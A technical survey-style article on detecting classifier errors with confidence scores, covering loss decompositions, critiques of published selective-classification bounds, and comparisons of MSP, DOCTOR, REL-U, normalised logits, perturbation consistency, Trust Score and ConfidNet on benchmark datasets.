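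### Splitting the loss into three parts

Most classifiers learn by minimising a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, which raises the question of how much of that loss relates to finding errors. The usual losses are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is lowest only when the stated probabilities equal the true ones. Examples are log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, and the Brier score, which uses squared differences between the stated probabilities and the actual outcome.

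Zhu and colleagues use a general formula that splits such a loss into three parts, and *Beyond calibration* (2022) points out that it also applies to the confidence in the predicted class alone. With squared differences, this version is short. Let s be the confidence score, y the correctness label (1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong), and r the actual accuracy among all predictions with score s. Then

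average of (s − y)² = average of (s − r)² + average of (r − q)² + average of q(1 − q)

The three terms on the right are:

- Calibration loss, which measures how far each score is from the accuracy of the predictions that share it.
- Grouping loss, which measures how much the true chance of being correct varies among predictions with the same score.
- Irreducible loss, which comes from the ambiguity of the inputs and would remain even if the score equalled q(x).

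The table applies the formula to four scores for the clear and blurred photographs. The network and its answers are the same in every row.

| Score if clear | Score if blurred | Calibration loss | Grouping loss | Irreducible loss | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 | 0.1600 | 0.500 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1375 | 0.734 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.0325 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.1700 | 0.734 |
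| 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.0900 | 0 | 0.1375 | 0.2275 | 0.266 |

Giving every photograph a score of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated and has a lower average loss than giving clear photographs 0.70 and blurred ones 0.60. But the two-score method ranks the photographs as well as possible, while a constant score can't distinguish clear ones from blurred ones. Choosing the method with the lower average loss would therefore be a mistake here.

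Grouping loss alone doesn't measure ranking either. The scores in the last row separate the two kinds of photograph completely, so their grouping loss is zero, but they rank the two kinds in the wrong order. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about scores that separate predictions well but give errors higher confidence. They argue that calibration and separation together are necessary and sufficient for accurate probabilities. Finding errors requires less, as the third row shows.

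The formula also suggests how calibration can improve while error detection gets worse. A training method that lowers confidence on all inputs may reduce calibration loss but increase grouping loss. Zhu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why some calibration-oriented training harms error detection. The explanation is hard to check directly because grouping loss depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows for real photographs.

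When answers are scored by log loss, the best rule for rejecting them depends on both the ambiguity of the input and the network's own error. The expected log loss on an input is the uncertainty in the true class probabilities plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses this to restate the optimal rule as a limit on the divergence. The limit is stricter for ambiguous inputs because their expected loss is already high, so the network's probabilities must be closer to the true ones for its answer to be accepted.

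### The gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot tried to break down the distance between a real confidence score and a perfect one. At each coverage, they subtract the accuracy of the answers the score accepts from the accuracy a perfect ordering would achieve, and they call the difference the selective classification gap. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives E-AURC.

They then state an upper limit, or bound, on the gap. For two classes, labelled 0 and 1, let η(x) be the true probability of class 1. The gap is supposed to be no larger than the sum of five terms:

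1. Bayes noise is the average over the accepted inputs of 1 − max(η, 1 − η), the chance that even the best possible answer is wrong.
2. Approximation error is the average of |q − η| over the accepted inputs. It is meant to show how far the classifier is from the best possible one.
3. Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. It equals the average q(x) of the best inputs to accept minus the average q(x) of those that the score accepts.
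4. Statistical noise comes from using a finite test set, and shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of its size.
5. A miscellaneous term covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

This is a sensible list of things that can go wrong, but it is false as a mathematical bound. Suppose η(x) is 0.1 for every input and the classifier always answers 1, so it is right 10% of the time. At a coverage of 0.1, a perfect ordering would accept only correct answers, for an accuracy of 1. All the inputs have the same q(x), so any real score gets an accuracy of 0.1, and the gap is 0.9. The Bayes noise is 0.1, the approximation error is |0.1 − 0.1| = 0, and the ranking error is also 0. The last two terms vanish with unlimited test data, perfect optimisation and no distribution shift. The sum is therefore 0.1, far below the gap of 0.9.

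The bound also fails for more ordinary classifiers than one that is wrong 90% of the time. Suppose 80% of inputs certainly belong to class 1, the other 20% belong to it with probability 0.2, and the classifier again always answers 1. It is right 84% of the time. Even with the best possible score, the gap at 84% coverage is about 0.038, while the bound's terms add up to only 0.010.

Much of the problem comes from the approximation term. When the classifier answers 1, q equals η by definition, so the term is zero however bad the answer is. Swapping the names of the two classes in the first example changes the term from 0 to 0.8 and the sum from 0.1 to 0.9, although nothing real has changed. Using the average of max(η, 1 − η) − q instead could repair the bound, but the Bayes noise and approximation error would then add up to the selective risk, which the gap can never exceed anyway.

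The longer proof in the appendix doesn't establish the bound either. The classifier's accuracy is the average of q(x), so q(x) can equal 1 for at most that share of inputs, but the proof says "at least". In the first example, the accuracy is 10%, but q(x) isn't 1 for any input. The same bound appears in an earlier version in Rabanser's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, and remains in the version from October 2025.

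One line of the appendix proof is exactly right, however, and contains the most useful part of the result. At any coverage,

gap = (accuracy of a perfect ordering − accuracy of the ordering by q) + (accuracy of the ordering by q − actual accuracy)

The first bracket is a remainder that depends only on the classifier and the inputs, so no score can remove it. The second is the ranking error, which a better score can reduce. The published proof drops the remainder on the incorrect grounds that the other terms cover it. In the example with 10% accuracy, the remainder is the entire gap of 0.9.

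The clear and blurred photographs show how the balance can vary. Suppose a score is the same for all of them, so that the user effectively accepts photographs at random. The accuracy is 0.80 at any coverage:

| Coverage | Perfect ordering | Ordering by q | Actual accuracy | Remainder | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 1 | 0.8375 | 0.80 | 0.1625 | 0.0375 |

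The gap is 0.20 in both rows. A better score could remove three quarters of it at 50% coverage but less than a fifth at 80%, where any further reduction would require a better classifier or more informative inputs. Rabanser and Papernot write that each component of the gap can be measured individually. On real data, though, researchers can measure the whole gap but have to estimate q(x) to divide it into components.

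### What the CIFAR-100 comparison adds

The experiments don't depend on the bound. On CIFAR-100, Rabanser compared plain MSP with temperature-scaled MSP, an averaged ensemble of five networks trained from different starting points, and self-adaptive training, which adjusts the training labels according to the network's earlier predictions. He measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the bins, giving fuller bins more weight. Lower is better for both ECE and the gap, which is averaged over all coverages.

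| Network | Measure | MSP | Temperature scaling | Self-adaptive training | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Gap | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.065 |
| | ECE | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | Gap | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.052 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | Gap | 0.031 | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| | ECE | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.030 |

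The clearest evidence that calibration and ranking are separate comes from the small network. Temperature scaling removed about 94% of its calibration error but barely changed the gap. The comparison is fair because temperature scaling does not change the network's answers, so its errors stay the same.

Ensembles had the smallest gap for all three networks. Rabanser attributes this to better ranking, but the evidence is weaker here because ensembles and self-adaptive training also change which answers are wrong, which alone can change the average gap. Part of the improvement could also come from a smaller remainder. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that training methods often affect accuracy and ranking together, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

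The advice based on this theory also changed between versions. The thesis recommended binning and vector scaling, which adjusts the logits of each class separately, to improve the ranking. The October 2025 version advises against both, citing evidence that they lower AUROC, which is possible because both methods can change the ranking.

### Predicting the network's own loss

Since q(x) is unknown, researchers need another way to tell whether a better score is possible. One option is to train a second model to predict the first one's loss. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) studies when this can work. A classifier's probabilities already imply an estimate of its own loss. If the loss only measures whether an answer is right or wrong, that estimate is 1 − MSP, so an MSP of 0.8 implies a 20% chance of error. The second model's advantage is how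 much lower its mean squared error is than this estimate's.

Gollakota and colleagues connect this advantage to multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. If every photograph in the running example has a score of 0.80, the network is calibrated overall but not on the blurred photographs, where it is right only 65% of the time. A second model that can recognise blur would predict a 5% chance of error for clear photographs and 35% for blurred ones, giving it an advantage of 0.0225.

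That figure is also the grouping loss of the constant score, because the advantage of a second model given q(x) would be exactly the calibration loss plus the grouping loss. Only the irreducible part of the loss would remain.

Under the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues, as Rabanser and Papernot state it, the multicalibration error is at least half the best advantage available to a given family of second models, and at most the square root of the best advantage in a somewhat larger family. So if a second model clearly beats the network's own estimate, the network must be miscalibrated on some groups, and if such groups exist, some second model can use them to beat that estimate. Only groups that the chosen family of models can pick out count, so a simple second model may miss a problem that a more flexible one would find.

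Rabanser and Papernot also claim that the ranking error at any coverage is at most √(2 × advantage). Their proof drops a factor of 1/coverage, and the claim fails when coverage is low. Suppose the network is certain to be right on 1% of inputs, has a 50% chance of being right on the rest, and gives every input a score of 0.505. At 1% coverage, the best ordering would have an accuracy of 1, but the actual accuracy is 0.505, so the ranking error is 0.495. The best possible advantage is about 0.0025, so the claim would limit the ranking error to 0.07.

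A corrected version is

ranking error ≤ √(2 × advantage / coverage)

where the advantage is that of a second model that knows q(x), and the network's own confidence sets the order. This gives a limit of 0.70 in the example. The corrected bound still supports their main idea, that a network whose loss nobody can predict better than its own scores do must rank its answers nearly as well as possible. It just offers much less assurance to a user who accepts only a small share of answers.

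Their converse claim, that a large advantage proves the ranking is poor, is false. The scores of 0.70 and 0.60 for clear and blurred photographs are a counterexample. A second model could have an advantage of 0.0325 over these scores, which is more than its advantage over the constant score, even though their ranking is already as good as possible. The whole advantage comes from correcting the calibration. A loss predictor therefore shows that better error detection is possible only if it improves the order of the predictions as well as their average loss.

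Rabanser and Papernot tested the idea with ResNet-18 networks. They held out a fifth of the training data, used it to train a small second network on the main network's internal features, and tracked the advantage as training went on. On CIFAR-10, the advantage hardly changed for any method. On CIFAR-100, it grew substantially for plain MSP and temperature scaling but stayed almost flat for self-adaptive training and ensembles. On Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes of car photographs, it stayed flat only for the ensembles.

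The results don't support their conclusion that a classifier is "effectively oracle-optimal" whenever the second network can't improve on the classifier's own estimate. The plots show changes since the first round of training, so a flat line means the second network's advantage stayed the same, not necessarily that it was zero. A small second network might also miss patterns that a better one would find. Even if no model could predict the errors better, an unavoidable gap would still separate the classifier from a perfect ordering. The growth in this advantage on CIFAR-100 is more informative because it persisted after temperature scaling. It suggests that the main network's internal features contained information about its errors that MSP didn't use.

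## Tests of scores read from the network's output

The rest of the network's output may contain useful information that MSP leaves out. Researchers have tried many scores computed from the logits or softmax values, because these scores require no retraining and almost no extra computation.

### The founding experiment

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on nine classifiers. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a simple network with three layers of 256 units. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they used a wide residual network, which is similar to ResNet-18 but has wider layers. A linear classifier labelled IMDB film reviews positive or negative from the average of their word vectors. Other classifiers sorted news stories and newsgroup posts by topic, or labelled the words in newspaper articles and tweets by part of speech. For each classifier, they compared the MSPs of correct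 and incorrect test predictions.

| Task | Error rate | Mean MSP of wrong answers | AUROC | AUPR-Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.69% | 86% | 97% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 80% | 93% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 87% | 62% |
| IMDB film reviews | 11.9% | 74% | 82% | 36% |
| Newsgroups, 15 topics | 7.31% | 53% | 89% | 42% |
| Reuters news, 6 topics | 2.53% | 77% | 89% | 35% |
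| Reuters news, 40 topics | 7.55% | 62% | 91% | 45% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper | 3.68% | 71% | 96% | 51% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.59% | 69% | 89% | 53% |

MSP ranked answers far better than chance on all nine tasks. On images, AUROC fell as the error rate rose, but the pattern doesn't extend to text. The film-review classifier made fewer errors than the CIFAR-100 network, but its errors were harder to detect.

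The high average MSP of the wrong answers doesn't by itself prove that MSP is misleading when read as a probability, although Hendrycks and Gimpel took it as a sign of this. A perfectly calibrated classifier that gave every answer an MSP of 95% would be wrong 5% of the time, and its wrong answers would also average 95%. Better evidence is that the digit classifier gave images of random noise, which contain no digit, an average MSP of 91%.

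MSP can still rank most correct answers above the wrong ones. Flagging every answer with an MSP below 0.95 would catch a misclassified digit that scored 0.86, and would raise few false alarms if nearly all correct answers scored above 0.99.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also built a score that beat MSP, but they tested it only on OOD inputs, so it is unknown whether it would catch errors on ordinary digits. They added a decoder, which reconstructs the input from the network's internal features, and a small module trained to tell clean inputs from distorted ones. The module raised the average AUROC for detecting OOD inputs from 93% to 100% for the digit classifier and from 80% to 97% for a speech network.

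### Entropy, margins and the Gini index

MSP ignores how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Suppose a network gives "cat", "dog" and "frog" probabilities of 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02 for photograph A, and 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 for photograph B. MSP is the same for both, but four other common scores separate them:

| Score | Formula | Photo A | Photo B | More trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
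| Entropy | −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K) | 0.68 | 0.82 | A |
| Gini index | 1 − (p_1² + … + p_K²) | 0.43 | 0.47 | A |
| Softmax margin | largest probability − second largest | 0.42 | 0.55 | B |
| Logit margin | largest logit − second largest | 0.92 | 1.54 | B |

Entropy and the Gini index measure how widely the network spreads its probability across the classes, so lower values mean more confidence. The margins measure the top class's lead over the runner-up and rise with confidence. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) would be the ideal score if the softmax values were the true probabilities, so the other scores can beat it only if those values are systematically wrong.

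With two classes, all of these scores rank answers in the same order as MSP, because the second probability is one minus the first.

None of these scores is especially new. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) traces the logit margin to a 1990 system for reading handwritten zip codes. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the softmax output and a uniform distribution, which equals a constant minus the entropy. Its results were close to those of MSP.

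### DOCTOR

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, made a more theoretical case for the Gini index. The best rule rejects an answer when its odds of being wrong exceed some threshold γ. Since the true odds are unknown, they estimated the chance of error from the softmax output in two ways. One version, D_β, uses 1 − MSP. The other, D_α, uses the Gini index, which is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax probabilities would differ. D_α rejects an answer if

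Gini index / (1 − Gini index) > γ.

They then proved limits on the true chance of error. If g is the sum of the squared softmax probabilities,

1 − √g − Δ ≤ chance of error ≤ 1 − g + Δ

where Δ grows with the divergence between the softmax probabilities and the true ones. This connects the Gini index to the quantity that matters, but it doesn't give a reason to prefer it to MSP. The limits are informative only when Δ is small. If the softmax probabilities are exactly right, 1 − MSP *is* the chance of error, and the Gini index merely overestimates it.

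The experiments also don't show clearly whether D_α is better than MSP. With only the softmax output available, D_α had an AUROC of 94.0% on CIFAR-10, against 93.8% for MSP, and 87.0% against 86.9% on CIFAR-100. The two tied on two other image datasets. On IMDB reviews D_α led by 84.4% to 83.7%, but that gap can't reflect a real difference between the scores, because with two classes they rank all reviews in the same order.

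D_β's rule, 1 − MSP > γ × MSP, is the same as MSP < 1/(1 + γ), so it only rescales MSP's threshold and should give the same AUROC. Yet Granese and colleagues report an AUROC of 68.5% for D_β on CIFAR-10, 25 points below MSP. Cattelan and Silva suspect numerical imprecision from computing the curves at a limited number of thresholds. If so, the small differences in favour of D_α are weak evidence.

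A second form of DOCTOR first adjusts the image very slightly, based on how the score changes with each pixel. This raised the AUROC of D_α on CIFAR-10 to 95.2%. When set to catch 95% of the errors, it rejected 13.9% of the correct answers instead of 17.9%. Granese and colleagues had no separate validation data and reported the settings that did well on average across the datasets, so the same gain might not appear on new data.

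### Learning which confusions matter

The Gini index treats all pairs of classes alike. A network that often mistakes cats for dogs, but hardly ever for frogs, should perhaps worry more about a photograph that looks partly like each of the first two. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, built this idea into a score called REL-U:

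relative uncertainty = the sum of d_ij × p_i × p_j over all pairs of classes i and j

Setting every d_ij to 1 for different classes, and to 0 for a class paired with itself, gives the Gini index. Dadalto and colleagues instead calculate the weights from held-out predictions with known correctness labels. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking, the weight for two different classes is

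d_ij = max(0, λ × average of p_i p_j over wrong answers − (1 − λ) × average of p_i p_j over correct answers)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two groups. A pair gets a large weight if the network tends to split its probability between those classes when it is wrong.

If the weight is 1 for the cat and dog pair and 0.1 for the other pairs, photograph A has a relative uncertainty of 0.40 and photograph B has 0.24. B is therefore trusted more than A, the reverse of their order under the Gini index. On CIFAR-10, the learned weights were high for cats and dogs, which the network often confused.

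Dadalto and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained ResNet-34 had an FPR95 on CIFAR-10 of 25.8% with MSP, 14.3% with DOCTOR and 14.1% with REL-U. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 42.9%, 34.9% and 32.7%. REL-U was best in 11 of 20 combinations of network, dataset and training method.

These seemingly large gains over MSP have two weaknesses. Dadalto and colleagues tuned a temperature and a change to the input image for DOCTOR and REL-U on part of the test set, while MSP had nothing to tune. They also report that AUROC was similar for all the methods, so the advantage depends heavily on the chosen threshold.

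A second experiment in the same paper, which fixed λ at 0.5 and left the images unchanged, gives a better idea of what the learned weights contribute. Before calibration, DOCTOR did slightly better than REL-U on all four combinations of network and CIFAR dataset. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, REL-U had an FPR95 of 51.7% against 76.0% for DOCTOR. But this network was badly calibrated, and temperature scaling changed the figures to 53.0% for REL-U and 55.4% for DOCTOR, so adjusting a single temperature could achieve most of what the learned weights had.

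### Repairing the logits

Researchers disagree about whether temperature scaling helps to detect errors. Zhu and colleagues include it among the popular calibration methods that tend to hinder misclassification detection. Cattelan and Silva found that the effect depends on the network and on how one chooses the temperature. Researchers usually choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, but Cattelan and Silva chose the one that gave the lowest AURC, the measure they wanted to improve.

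They also proposed a score that doesn't use softmax at all. It subtracts the average logit, μ, from every logit, and then divides the largest result by a measure of the overall size of the logits:

normalised maximum logit = (z_max − μ) / (|z_1 − μ|^p + … + |z_K − μ|^p)^(1/p)

The only setting is p, which they chose from the whole numbers 0 to 10. Larger values make the biggest logits count for more.

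An example with 1,000 classes shows why this might help. For one photograph, the top class has a logit of 7 and the other 999 have a logit of 0. For another, the top class has a logit of 8, the second has 7 and the remaining 998 have 0.

| Score | No close rival | One close rival |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| MSP at a temperature of 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.88 |
| Normalised maximum logit, p = 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

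For the first photograph, each of the other 999 classes has only a tiny probability, but together they add up to almost half the total, so MSP gives this photograph the lower confidence score. This ranking is wrong if the network overestimates the probabilities of unlikely classes. A low temperature and the normalised logit both correct the error by reducing the influence of those classes.

Cattelan and Silva compared these scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, using 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing. They looked most closely at EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network that had the lowest AUROC in an earlier survey of ImageNet classifiers, and VGG16, an older, less accurate network whose MSP already worked well.

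| Score | AUROC, EfficientNet-V2-XL | AUROC, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 77.3% | 86.6% |
| Entropy | 68.9% | 85.6% |
| Gini index (DOCTOR's D_α) | 76.7% | 86.5% |
| Softmax margin | 79.9% | 86.0% |
| Logit margin | 86.0% | 84.8% |
| Maximum logit, unnormalised | 63.5% | 78.8% |
| MSP, temperature chosen by log loss | 81.1% | 86.5% |
| MSP, temperature chosen by AURC | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| Normalised maximum logit | 87.4% | 85.5% |

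For EfficientNet, the scores that give the most weight to the most probable classes did best, and entropy, which uses the probabilities of all 1,000 classes, did much worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP). We would expect this if the network gave too much probability to unlikely classes. For VGG16, no score was more than negligibly better than MSP.

With MSP as the confidence score, EfficientNet's error rate on the images it accepted never fell below 5%, so no threshold could bring it down to 2%. With the normalised logit, the network could classify 55.3% of the images at a 2% error rate.

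Cattelan and Silva found a worthwhile gain for 58 of the 84 networks. They recommend keeping MSP for the other 26, a choice that is easy to make from the tuning data. The normalised logit came close to its best performance with fewer than 500 labelled images, or fewer than one per class. After tuning, classifiers of similar accuracy were also about equally good at detecting their own errors. EfficientNet's logits therefore already contained the information needed to find its errors, and its poor showing came from how its confidence score was calculated from them.

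The networks that normalisation improved most tended to have low maximum softmax probabilities, and very confident networks usually needed no correction, so overconfidence was not the cause of the poor ranking of predictions. This contradicted the initial hypothesis that large logits marked overconfident mistakes, which normalisation would penalise.

### Rerunning the network on altered inputs

All the scores so far use the network's response to a single version of the input, apart from the tiny adjustment in DOCTOR's second form. Another approach is to alter the image slightly and see whether the answer changes. An answer that stays the same after a small change in contrast seems more trustworthy.

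*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (Bahat and Shakhnarovich, 2018) begins by measuring how much the softmax output changes under each of five image alterations: a horizontal flip, horizontal blur, greyscale conversion, increased contrast and brightness correction. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the flip gave an AUROC of 80.9%, about the same as MSP's 80.7%. The other four alterations did worse.

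They then trained a small network to predict errors from the logits of all six versions of the image. It sorted the classes by their logits on the original image and kept only the top few, so it learned from the shape of the output and not from the names of the classes. Training it on the original image alone showed how much the altered versions added:

| Dataset | MSP | Trained on original logits | Trained on all six versions |
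|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 80.7% | 81.3% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 84.8% | 86.4% |
| ImageNet | not reported | 86.6% | 87.5% |

The altered images helped on all three datasets, though by less than a point on ImageNet. We can't tell from these experiments whether the gain came from disagreement between the versions or just from using six versions of the photograph instead of one.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, from October 2026, tests disagreement more directly. It uses six mild alterations: a rotation of two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of these that leave the answer unchanged, and confidence deviation is the average change in MSP. The consistency score combines them:

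consistency = ½ × label stability + ½ × (1 − confidence deviation)

If five of six alterations leave the answer as "cat" and MSP moves by 0.06 on average, consistency is about 0.89.

The paper's first theorem concerns when an answer can change at all. Treat the changes in all the logits as a single arrow, whose length is the square root of the sum of their squares. If an alteration changes the answer, then

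logit margin on the original image ≤ √2 × length of the logit change.

For a rival class to overtake the top one, the fall in the top logit plus the rise in the rival's must at least equal the margin, which is the gap between the two highest logits. Two numbers can add up to at most √2 times the square root of the sum of their squares, and changing the other logits can only increase the length of the overall change. The change in the logits must therefore have a length of at least the margin divided by √2. For logits of 4.0 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", the smallest change that lets "dog" catch up lowers "cat" by 0.5 and raises "dog" by 0.5, which has a length of about 0.71.

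Whether an answer flips therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how far the logits move. A second theorem covers the case where, among images with identical original logits, the changes in the logits are statistically independent of whether the answer is correct. In that case, adding label stability and confidence deviation can't raise AUROC above that of the best possible score based on the original logits. Consistency could still beat a weaker score based on those logits, possibly including MSP.

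To see whether the condition was plausible, the experiment grouped images with similar margins and asked whether larger logit changes marked the errors. They barely did, with an average AUROC of only 51.5%. This is only an approximate check, because images with the same margin can still differ in their other logits. But the direct comparisons on unaltered data point the same way:

| Networks | MSP | Logit margin | Consistency | Label stability alone |
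|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks, only the last layer retrained | 87.6% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| Vision transformers, only the last layer retrained | 89.1% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 70.7% |
| Networks trained in full on CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 92.1% | 90.4% | 78.1% |

The first two rows average results from CIFAR-10, STL-10, landscape photographs and retinal scans. The 5.7-point deficit in the first row has a 95% confidence interval of 4.3 to 7.3. Entropy reached 87.0% on the same networks, and temperature scaling left MSP's average at 87.6%. The consistency score took about 8 to 15 times as long to compute as a single run. Adding its two components to a model that already had MSP and the margin lowered AUROC by about a tenth of a point.

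The same experiments suggest why Bahat and Shakhnarovich nevertheless saw a gain. On the networks trained in full on CIFAR-10, averaging the predictions over flipped and slightly shifted copies of the image raised AUROC from 92.0% to 93.9%. Averaging uses the extra copies to improve the estimate of each probability, whereas label stability only counts disagreements. Bahat and Shakhnarovich's detector received all six sets of logits, so it could have learned something like an average. Across 13 other networks, however, averaging left AUROC unchanged at 86.5%.

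Consistency did better when something had corrupted the original output. Attackers can compute tiny changes to an image that make a network confidently wrong. Against the weakest such attack in the study, consistency separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 82.9%. MSP scored 37.0%, worse than chance, because the attack had raised the network's confidence. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but only with a much less effective attack. In one test, the share of attacks that changed the network's answer fell from 98% to 6%.

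The other exception was CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, where consistency beat the logit margin by 5 to 11 points. Blurring removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after a blur probably depended on the noise. Combining the consistency measures with the usual confidence scores added 13 points when the combined model was trained on labelled images with the same kind of noise. The gain was 0.9 points when it was trained on clean images alone, and 0.2 points when it was trained on blur, weather and other non-noise corruptions. The combination therefore adds very little for a user without labelled examples of the noise.

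## Tests of scores that use hidden features or a second network

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines the features into logits. MSP depends only on the logits, but the features may contain other signs that an answer is wrong. Researchers have looked for these signs by comparing the features with those of training examples, or by training a second network to predict the classifier's mistakes.

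### What MSP leaves out

ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, represents each photograph with 768 features. Its last layer turns them into 1,000 logits, one for each ImageNet class, and MSP reduces these to one number. Shin and Kim point out that, for any given photograph, MSP responds to small changes in the features along one direction and hardly at all along the other 767.

Networks with more features than classes lose some of this information when they compute the logits. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so they can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any of the 1,000 ImageNet logits. In ViT-B/16, the logits can preserve everything in the features, and the loss comes from reducing the logits to a single number.

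The figure of 767 is less damaging to MSP than it sounds, because any smooth score that is a single number, even the ideal score q(x), is unaffected by small changes in all but one direction. MSP is at a disadvantage only if the changes that don't affect it help to predict errors, and experiments have to determine whether they do.

### Trust Score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed checking each answer against the training examples nearby. Their Trust Score is a ratio of two distances:

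Trust Score = distance to the nearest class other than the predicted one / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its closest training example. Suppose a photograph is 2 units from the closest cat, 3 from the closest dog and more than 3 from any frog. The answer "cat" gets a Trust Score of 3/2, or 1.5, and the answer "dog" gets 2/3, or about 0.67. A value below 1 means some other class is closer than the predicted one.

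A single mislabelled or very unusual training example could distort these distances, so the method can first discard a fixed share of each class's examples. It removes the most isolated ones, which are those farthest from their tenth-nearest neighbour in the same class.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about how the classes are spread out, a high enough Trust Score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier, and a low enough one means it probably doesn't. They note that this doesn't guarantee that the score can predict errors. Even the best possible classifier can be wrong, as with the 100 identical blurred photographs, where the best answer was "cat" but 35 of them showed something else.

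On five small datasets with relatively few features, the score identified right and wrong answers better than the classifier's own confidence did, whether the classifier was a neural network, a random forest or a logistic regression. The advantage shrank as a network for reading digits became more accurate. On larger image datasets, the score offered little or no improvement, whichever of the network's last layers supplied the features. Jiang, Kim and colleagues called their CIFAR-100 finding "essentially a negative result".

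Trust Score also did poorly in later tests on large networks. In Shin and Kim's experiments with corrupted and unusual ImageNet photographs, it matched or beat MSP's AUROC in only 17 of 385 test conditions.

### ConfidNet: predicting the probability of the true class

A second network can learn to recognize a classifier's mistakes instead of relying on a fixed formula. Corbière, Thome and colleagues built one called ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). It takes the frozen classifier's features as input, passes them through five layers and outputs a confidence score between 0 and 1.

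ConfidNet is trained to predict the softmax probability that the classifier gave to the true class, rather than a yes-or-no correctness label. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.70 for "cat", 0.28 for "dog" and 0.02 for "frog", and so predicts "cat". The target is 0.70 if the photograph shows a cat and 0.28 if it shows a dog, while MSP is 0.70 in both cases.

The true class is known only for labelled examples, so ConfidNet has to estimate the target for new photographs. Training minimises the squared difference between its output and the target. In a second stage, Corbière and colleagues also adjusted a copy of the layers that produce the features, leaving the original layers unchanged for the classifier.

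A target above 1/2 guarantees that the answer is right, since no other class can have a higher probability. With K classes, a target below 1/K guarantees that it is wrong, because the largest probability is always at least 1/K. Between these values it could be either:

| Softmax for cat, dog, frog | True class | Answer | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | cat | right | 0.40 |
| 0.55, 0.42, 0.03 | dog | wrong | 0.42 |

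A wrong answer can have a higher target than a right one when both targets are between 0.33 and 0.5 with three classes, or between 0.01 and 0.5 with 100. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between the targets of right and wrong answers on CIFAR-10, possibly because overconfident networks rarely give the true class a probability in this range.

Even a perfectly trained ConfidNet could only predict the average target for photographs with the same features. In the first example, if 60% of such photographs show cats and 40% show dogs, that average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.53. If the softmax values were exactly right, the average would be the sum of their squares, which is one minus the Gini index, and ConfidNet would rank answers as the Gini index does. It can do better than the Gini index only by learning where the softmax values are wrong.

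Training a network on correctness labels would instead push its score toward 0.60, the actual chance that "cat" is right and so the ideal score. The true-class probability is therefore not a better target in principle, but it may be easier to learn because it distinguishes near misses from confident mistakes.

Corbière and colleagues compared the scores on the same frozen classifiers. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CamVid contains road scenes in which the network classifies every pixel.

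| Dataset | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Trust Score | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR-Error, MSP | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 97.1% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 37.7% | 57.4% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 98.6% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 35.1% | 45.9% |
| SVHN | 93.2% | 92.2% | 93.4% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 88.5% | 92.1% | 45.4% | 49.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.7% | 84.2% | 86.3% | 72.0% | 73.7% |
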